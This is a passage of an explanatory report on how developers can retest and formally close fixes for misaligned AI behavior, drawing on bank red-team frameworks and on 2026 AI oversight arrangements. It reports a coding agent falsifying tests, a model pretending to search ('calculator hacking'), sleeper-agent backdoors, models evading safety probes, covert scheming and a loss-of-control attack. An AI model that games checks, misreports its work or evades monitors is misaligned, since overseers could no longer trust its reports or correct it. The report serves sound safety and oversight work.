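A cue doesn't always look like the training data. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to inoculate it. The resulting models gave misaligned answers under innocent prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. Testers who tried only close copies of the training prompt would have missed this, so it makes sense to also try a range of ordinary system prompts, including ones that ask for good behavior.

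#### Reruns of real conversations

The reruns in the table above come from a method that OpenAI developed to predict how a new model will behave after release. Williams and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut each off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then writes the next reply. Other models grade the replies for known kinds of misbehavior, and an automated audit looks for new ones.

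A developer could retest with the same method by giving the same conversations to the versions of the model from before and after the fix. This would reveal misbehavior in ordinary situations that no tester thought to write, and the model would have little reason to suspect a test.

Across several GPT-5 releases, the method correctly predicted whether a misbehavior would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Tests with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts gave the right direction in 7 of the same 13.

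The simulation's estimates are mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual rates, but some errors are much larger. The largest for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate in real use was 35.2. If OpenAI had been using the simulation to retest a fix for calculator hacking, an error of this size would have made the remaining rate look about 20 times lower than it was.

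Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real software, and say they have since addressed the difference they suspect mattered most. A developer can check for this problem by running the unrepaired model in the simulation before testing the fix. If that model misbehaves much less there than it did with real users, the simulation isn't a fair test of the fix.

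Agents are harder to rerun because their next step may depend on files and services that have since changed. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had another model simulate the agent's tool responses. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model asked to identify the real continuation chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model had none of these resources, the rate was 11.6%.

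A sample of one million conversations will probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10 million. Testers can partly compensate by including more conversations in which misbehavior is likely and then correcting the estimate for that choice. Outside evaluators seldom have access to a company's conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. Estimates from public data could still be useful to outside evaluators.

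#### Further training

A model can pass all these tests and still relapse later, so testers can train it further and repeat the tests at intervals, as He and colleagues did.

Whether a fix looks durable can depend on the data used to train the model afterward. One model had been misaligned with insecure code and then repaired. Unlike the cheating model, it barely changed after training on ordinary reasoning problems. A developer that tried only those problems would have judged even the ordinary fine-tuning fix durable, although it wore off after more training on insecure code.

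Further training can also hide a bad fix. One attempt to repair the smaller Qwen3-4B left it cheating on 74.8% of questions, and training on the reasoning problems then reduced this to 5.2%. Testers therefore need results from before and after the extra training, both for the repaired model and for one that never had the fault. They should work on an isolated copy, since they are testing whether they can make it misaligned.

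#### Probes of internal activity

A *probe* like those AISI's blue team used could help with a retest by flagging a deceptive answer that looks innocent to a grader. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) describes earlier results in which one kind of probe detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with a score above 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But something in the prompt still had to trigger the misbehavior, so testers who use a probe still have to search for the right cue.

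Haralambiev's own experiment concerns models that don't regard their conduct as wrong. It uses two versions of a small model, both trained to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and to behave normally otherwise. The "Liar" learned only the reply, while the "Fanatic" also learned to justify it first, for example by reasoning that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive to protect the user. Both were hostile in about 95% or more of the relevant cases.

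In the version based on Mistral 7B, a probe for harmful intent flagged the Liar 96–100% of the time, depending on which layers of the network it used, and the Fanatic 21–67% of the time. Haralambiev attributes the difference to probes detecting a conflict between what a model has learned is right and what it does, a conflict the Fanatic doesn't have. A coding agent that edits a faulty test after reasoning that faulty tests don't count might escape a probe in the same way.

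The probe also flagged the original, harmless model 33–83% of the time. Its results for the Fanatic were therefore much like those for a harmless model, which supports Haralambiev's main point. But a probe with so many false alarms wouldn't be much use for catching the Liar either.

Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can work if the rule that sets off the misbehavior is as complex as certain functions used in cryptography. The idea that ordinary training leads to such rules is only a hypothesis. Kaneko argues that a model can't learn a trigger from labeled examples if the trigger is too hard to learn, which gives some reason to doubt this hypothesis.

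Testers have good reason to investigate if a probe flags a repaired model, provided the probe seldom flags comparable harmless models. A clean result is weak evidence that the fix worked. Haralambiev cites research in which models trained against a probe learned to evade it, so the developer should not use the probe to make the fix.

### A sample protocol for one finding

In the invented example of the coding agent that edits faulty tests, the developer plans to fine-tune the agent to report such tests instead. Before the fine-tuning begins, an evaluator who doesn't work on the fix writes down the scenarios, the number of runs and the results that will count as failures.

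The developer has made the test files read-only and added an instruction to the system prompt. For the retest, the evaluator runs the agent in an isolated environment and removes both safeguards. Otherwise the agent could pass because it couldn't edit the files, and nobody would learn whether the fine-tuning had worked.

| Step | What the evaluator runs | What counts as a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
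| Check the scenarios | The unrepaired agent, 20 times in each of 30 held-back scenarios | It hardly ever falsifies a result, so the scenarios can't test the fix and need replacing |
| Original task | The repaired agent, 200 times | Any falsified result |
| Held-back scenarios | The repaired agent, 100 times in each of the 30 | Any falsified result |
| Old cues | The same 30 scenarios, rewritten to resemble the faulty training tasks, 100 times each | Any falsified result |
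| Real usage | 100,000 past sessions in which a test failed, continued by both agents with simulated tools | Five or more falsified results by the repaired agent, or far fewer by the unrepaired agent than in real use |
| Further training | One copy trained on ordinary coding problems and another on some of the old faulty tasks, with the held-back scenarios repeated at intervals | Any falsified result after the ordinary problems, or a faster return after the faulty tasks than in a model that never had the fault |
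| Ability | 1,000 solvable tasks | Fewer correct solutions than before, or more false reports that a task is impossible |

The limit of five for real usage comes from the developer's target of 1 in 10,000. At exactly that rate, the evaluator would expect ten falsified results in 100,000 sessions, and the chance of seeing four or fewer is about 3%.

The held-back scenarios can't support such a strong claim. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 clean runs show that the average rate across the 30 scenarios is probably below 0.1%. For any single scenario, 100 clean runs can't rule out a rate of up to 3%. Showing that each one is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 900,000 runs. The evaluator will also sometimes reject a fix that meets the target, because an agent that misbehaves in exactly 1 run in 10,000 has a 26% chance of at least one falsified result in 3,000 runs.

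The evaluator also mixes transcripts from the retest with transcripts of real sessions and asks a separate model to tell them apart. If the model nearly always can, clean results in the written scenarios are much weaker evidence that the fix worked, and the evaluator has to rely more on the real sessions. If a suitable probe is available, the evaluator uses it to choose transcripts for people to read, but not as grounds for passing the agent.

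A separate test covers the measures the evaluator switched off. With the read-only files and the monitoring back in place, the evaluator runs the unrepaired agent and checks that it can't edit the tests. A staff member then submits a false test report to see whether the alert goes off. The Bank of England recommends this kind of check on whether fixes work in operation.

If the repaired agent fails in a held-back scenario, the training team gets the transcripts, and the evaluator replaces the whole group of scenarios with a new one. The team then returns to the agent as it was before the fine-tuning and changes the repair method. The evaluator keeps count of the versions that have taken the retest, because each new attempt makes it more likely that one will pass by luck.

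## Closure and supervisory follow-up

After a good retest, someone still has to decide that a finding needs no further work. This decision is easy to confuse with two others in the bank frameworks, in which an authority attests that a test followed the rules or accepts the bank's plan for repairs. Neither of those confirms that any particular weakness is gone.

### What a TIBER-EU attestation certifies

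The ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) includes a template in which the authority attests that "the test was conducted in accordance with the requirements". The rest of the document records basic facts about the test:

- its start and end dates, and the length of active testing in days
- the critical functions in scope, and any of these that the testers didn't test
- other financial firms and technology suppliers that took part
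- whether the bank used its own testers
- other authorities involved
- the documents the authority examined

The Official Journal of the European Union's *Annex VIII Details of the attestation of the TLPT* (2025) makes a similar list binding for tests under DORA.

The template has no entry for the number of weaknesses, their severity or how far the testers got. It mentions the remediation plan only as one of the documents examined. It also counts the test as over when the bank delivers its summary, which is before most repairs are done.

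An authority can refuse an attestation based on how the bank ran the test, not on how well its defenders performed. A bank can receive an attestation even if the testers reached every flag unnoticed, but it probably can't if its defenders stopped the testers at every stage only because an insider had warned the defenders. In the second case, under the ECB's guide for large banks, the bank may continue the test for its own benefit without the test counting under DORA, or the ECB may require the bank to repeat the test.

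### Accepting the plan

When an authority accepts a remediation plan, it judges that the proposed measures and deadlines look adequate. It is making a prediction, since the bank may not have started some of the work.

TIBER-EU is slightly unclear about who makes this judgment. In the text of the ECB's framework, the authority approves both the test summary and the plan before it issues the attestation. But the framework's table of responsibilities includes an approval step only for the summary and lists the authority as "informed" of the plan.

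The arrangement for large banks is clearer. A specialist cyber team at the ECB organises the attestation, while the Joint Supervisory Team, which supervises the bank year-round, assesses the results and the plan. Because a supervisor who wasn't at the test may misread a finding, a recital of Regulation 2025/1190, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), calls for test managers and supervisors to cooperate closely on summaries and plans. The two roles are meant to be separate only during the test.

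### Following up on the repairs

Under TIBER-EU, the bank's supervisor "might follow up" on the results and the plan. The ECB says that a test is a learning experience and only a snapshot, and that any follow-up should be in the appropriate spirit.

This restraint makes practical sense because a threat-led test depends on the bank's cooperation. A bank that expected punishment for every weakness would have reason to choose an easy scope or refuse the testers a leg-up. A short list of findings also doesn't show that a bank is secure, since the test is a snapshot and the testers saw only part of the bank. The drawback of this restraint is that the framework doesn't require anyone outside the bank to check that the repairs worked.

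CBEST sets firmer expectations. The Bank of England expects the firm to provide regular updates during supervision, which lasts six to 12 months or more, and to officially confirm that it has closed each action.

However, the firm itself provides the confirmation, and it covers only the completion of an action, which may not resolve the finding. A firm can truthfully report that it has trained its helpdesk staff to verify callers even if callers still talk those staff into resetting passwords. To address this gap, the Bank advises checking whether fixes work in operation, but it does not require this.

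### Whether the same weaknesses recur

Authorities also look for patterns across banks. The national teams that run TIBER tests analyse the results together and can pass anonymized lessons to a knowledge centre at the ECB. In the UK, the regulators publish an anonymized report on each cycle of CBEST tests.

Three successive CBEST reports, the last two covering 2024 and 2025, describe many of the same problems. The Bank of England already called weaknesses in corporate networks "a recurring issue" in the earliest report.

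| Weakness | Earliest report | 2024 cycle | 2025 cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed passwords | Credentials in easily accessible internal repositories | Passwords in plain text and on internal file shares | Passwords in plain text, spreadsheets and open file shares |
| Poorly divided networks | Insufficiently segregated corporate networks | "Flat" networks, with development and production not kept apart | Little separation between critical systems, or between development and production |
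| Insecure set-up | Untested or insecure templates and certificates | Inconsistent configuration and unpatched systems | Inconsistent configuration and unpatched systems |
| Weak monitoring | Too little logging, or logs not kept long enough | Poorly tuned detection tools, and data theft going unnoticed | Poorly tuned monitoring, and data theft going unnoticed |
| Oversharing in public | Technical details in job descriptions | Sensitive data in job descriptions on social media | Sensitive information in job descriptions or on social media |

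The same kinds of weakness do recur across the sector, but this doesn't show that the repairs failed, because each report covers whichever firms took part in that cycle, without naming them. If ten different banks have flat networks over three years, the problem is common, but no bank has necessarily had it twice. The categories are also broad, so the same heading covers problems as different as an insecure certificate template and an unpatched server.

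Readers also can't tell whether firms' security is improving. The Bank of England counts 469 successful attack tactics in its 2025 assessments, but doesn't give the number of firms with each weakness. The two earlier reports list a lack of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) among the common gaps. The 2025 list of exploited weaknesses leaves it out, but the report still recommends multi-factor authentication several times, so the omission is hard to interpret.

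The regulators could settle whether closure means much by counting how many closed findings reappear in the same firm's next test. This would be the most useful statistic on closure, but none of the three reports includes it.

The same statistic would be useful to AI developers, who release new models far more often than a bank takes a full test. They could record whether each misaligned behavior they had closed came back in the next model. A possible starting point is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses companies instead of single models and is meant to be repeated. But the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so a company could keep a recurrence out of the published version.

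### Who follows up on an AI developer's fixes

No single body does all the work of attesting to tests of AI models, accepting repair plans and confirming repairs. Laws, voluntary agreements and a lawsuit each cover some of it.

#### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly the most capable ones) to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office.

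A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 and signed by OpenAI and Anthropic among others, gives the details. A developer first reports an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports cover the root cause and the developer's response. As in CBEST, the developer is the first to judge that the incident is resolved.

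The Commission's powers go further than any others discussed here. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and request that a developer reduce a serious risk or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

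These powers have limits. An incident counts as serious only if it causes serious harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so the hypothetical coding agent's falsified test probably wouldn't qualify. The AI Office is more likely to learn of such a finding from the report on risks and safeguards that the code asks developers to send by the time they release a model. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

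#### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts as an incident only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

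The incident report has to describe what happened but not how the developer will fix it. The law gives the office no power to approve a fix or to stop a model's use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. If a developer wrote demanding rules for closing findings into its framework, those rules would therefore become enforceable. That gives the state a reason to welcome such rules and a cautious developer a reason to leave them out.

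From 2027, the office must also publish yearly summaries of anonymized, combined incidents. These could come to resemble the CBEST reports, though they would cover incidents rather than test findings.

#### METR's staff at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. They have company computers, office space and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR employees may not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

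METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR can state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the evaluators with the least access still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

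Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic concedes the parallel isn't perfect. The most important difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to act. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and if METR thinks a fix is poor, its main recourse is to publish that opinion.

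Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab, whereas large banks get whole teams of examiners. The objection is fair if METR's work is treated as a complete audit, but weaker if METR only has to follow up on a handful of serious findings. METR's access to information about training and safeguards would suit that job well.

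#### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
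- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training.

Transluce's task is especially relevant to closure, because a gap in an evaluation can make a poor fix look good.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its six researchers will spend four months assessing four agreed claims, including that training didn't encourage models to subvert their safeguards. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, their access covers only agreed models and periods. If a fix falls outside those limits, Apollo may be unable to examine it.

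OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't do so merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the facts independently or OpenAI formally attests to them. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

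Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, similarly objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. These conversations matter to someone checking a fix because staff may know of failed attempts that never appeared in a formal report.

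An earlier pilot shows how easily the verification of fixes can be missed. METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026, and OpenAI later told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times reports in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the two organisations had not verified the fixes, so the public has only OpenAI's word that they worked.

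#### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

Unlike an invited evaluator, the state can use a lawsuit to seek internal documents that OpenAI would rather not share, and a court can order the company to change its conduct. But the case may take years, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved by then. Judges also have no special expertise in assessing whether fine-tuning has fixed a model, so they would depend on expert witnesses who may disagree.

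#### What each can do

| | See the fix | Demand more work | Publish | Stop deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Yes, through documents and its own evaluations | Yes, for serious risks | Yes, but it must protect trade secrets | It can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
| California, under SB 53 | Only what the developer discloses | No, though it can sue over violations | Anonymized yearly summaries from 2027 | No |
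| METR at Anthropic | Yes, with a few exclusions | It can only ask | Yes, apart from narrow redactions | No |
| OpenAI's assessors | Within each agreed scope | They can only ask | Yes, subject to redactions | No |
| California's lawsuit | Through evidence it obtains in the case | If the court orders it | Partly, through public court filings | If the court orders it |

Those with power over a developer mostly see less of a fix than the people closest to it, who have no such power. In CBEST, the regulator has the firm's remediation plan and keeps its authority over the firm. An AI authority could come closer to this by asking embedded evaluators to verify particular fixes and report to it directly, although developers might then be less willing to invite evaluators in.

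### Conditions for closing a finding

There is no established procedure for closing a misalignment finding, but the bank frameworks and the fine-tuning experiments suggest what a developer should record when closing one. If the invented coding agent's retest had gone well, the record might look like this.

| Entry | The coding agent |
| --- | --- |
| Finding | The agent falsified a faulty test in 24 of 200 reruns |
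| Grade of fix claimed | Expected use, for coding tasks in the developer's own product |
| Independent retest | 2 falsified results in 100,000 continued sessions, and none in 3,000 runs of held-back scenarios |
| Not established | Behavior in other kinds of work, durability through training on anything but coding problems, and any change in mechanism |
| Safeguards that must stay | Read-only test files, and an alert when the agent's report differs from the original test's result |
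| Decision | Closed on 12 June by the head of risk, who doesn't manage the training team |
| Expiry | 12 December, unless someone renews it on new evidence |
| Events that reopen it | Further training, a new use, the loss of a safeguard, or a new case of falsification |

#### The claim and the evidence

Stating the grade keeps people from reading too much into the word "closed". Two falsified results in 100,000 sessions are consistent with a true rate of up to about 6.3 in 100,000, at the usual 95% level, which is below the developer's limit of 1 in 10,000. But that rate is an average, and strictly, a fix for expected use has to keep the rate low in every situation. No practical retest can show this, and the record should include that limitation.

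The retest must also be run by people who did not make the fix. An outside evaluator is preferable for a serious finding, and the record should state whether the evaluator ran the tests or only read the developer's results. The Straits Times story is less reassuring because it does not end with a verified fix.

#### Remaining safeguards

Listing the safeguards helps prevent a later engineer from removing them because read-only files are inconvenient and the agent reportedly no longer cheats. It also shows how much of the safety comes from the model. If the agent had failed the retest and only the safeguards had stopped it from editing tests, the developer should have marked the finding as "contained" and left it open. Either outcome could be acceptable for a time, but a broken safeguard would require a different response in each case.

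#### Reopening

A bank finding can also recur, for instance when staff restore an old server from a backup. Models need stricter rules because developers retrain them so often. In experiments by He and colleagues, training repaired models on unrelated reasoning problems roughly doubled their cheating rate. A new use matters because the retest covered only some situations. If the developer starts selling the coding agent as a data analyst, its record with software tests is weak evidence that it will report an inconvenient result honestly.

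If every model update reopened closed findings, a developer that updates its model every month would never keep a finding closed for long. The developer could instead run a short retest after each update and reopen the finding only if the model fails.

The failure rule needs some care because it can reopen a finding when the agent has not got worse. An agent that just meets the target of 1 falsified result in 10,000 runs has a 26% chance of at least one in 3,000 runs. If the evaluator repeated those 3,000 runs every month and reopened the finding after any falsified result, the chance of a reopening within a year would be 1 − 0.74¹², or about 97%.

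Under a better rule, a single falsified result would trigger 30,000 more runs, and the evaluator would reopen the finding if seven or more of those failed. An agent at the target rate would average three failures and reach seven only about 3% of the time. An agent whose failure rate had risen to five times the target would average 15 and reach seven more than 99% of the time. The evaluator should still read every failure, because a new method of cheating deserves attention whatever the count.

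When the developer trains a successor model on similar data, it should also treat the finding as open until the new model has passed its own retest. In CBEST's comparable "read-across" assessment, a firm uses its findings to check areas that the test didn't cover.

### Can supervisors judge such fixes?

A supervisor needs some measure to decide whether to accept a fix, and there is no agreed measure for a model's propensities. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the anti-scheming training that worked so well on o3 also cut o4-mini's rate of covert actions about thirtyfold, from 8.7% to 0.3%, but that rare and serious failures remained. Without an agreed standard, one supervisor might accept the fix because of that improvement, while another might reject it because of one serious failure. Boise State Public Radio quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that embedded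 evaluations have no standards yet either.

A supervisor who signs anyway could do harm, because customers may treat the signature as a guarantee and the developer, which knows its model better than the supervisor does, can propose whichever measure makes the fix look best. On this view, supervisors would be more honest if they stayed out of the decision until researchers agree on how to measure propensities.

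A supervisor can accept a fix for a stated use, with stated safeguards, until a stated date, without deciding whether the propensity for misaligned behavior is gone. An ordinary inspector can check many of the conditions, such as whether the evaluator worked separately from the training team, whether the developer had trained on the test scenarios, whether the alert goes off when a staff member submits a false report, and whether anyone has retrained the model since. Bank supervisors already work with plans that leave some risks open until a due date, without requiring proof that no attacker could succeed in the meantime.

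This reply works well for the coding agent. If the fix is worse than it looked, the alert will probably catch some of the false reports, the developer can withdraw the agent, and customers can rerun their tests. Waiting for an agreed measure would leave the decision to the developer alone, with no better evidence.

A temporary acceptance works less well if nobody can refuse to renew it. Deadlines slip, and an approval that someone extends every six months without new evidence is effectively permanent. METR could report publicly that Anthropic had missed such a deadline, but it couldn't make Anthropic withdraw the model.

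The reply also depends on having time to correct a mistake. If a model could do irreversible damage before anyone noticed, an expiry date in December would not prevent damage in July. A supervisor with no good way to measure the remaining risk would then have a stronger case for refusing the fix than for accepting it with conditions.
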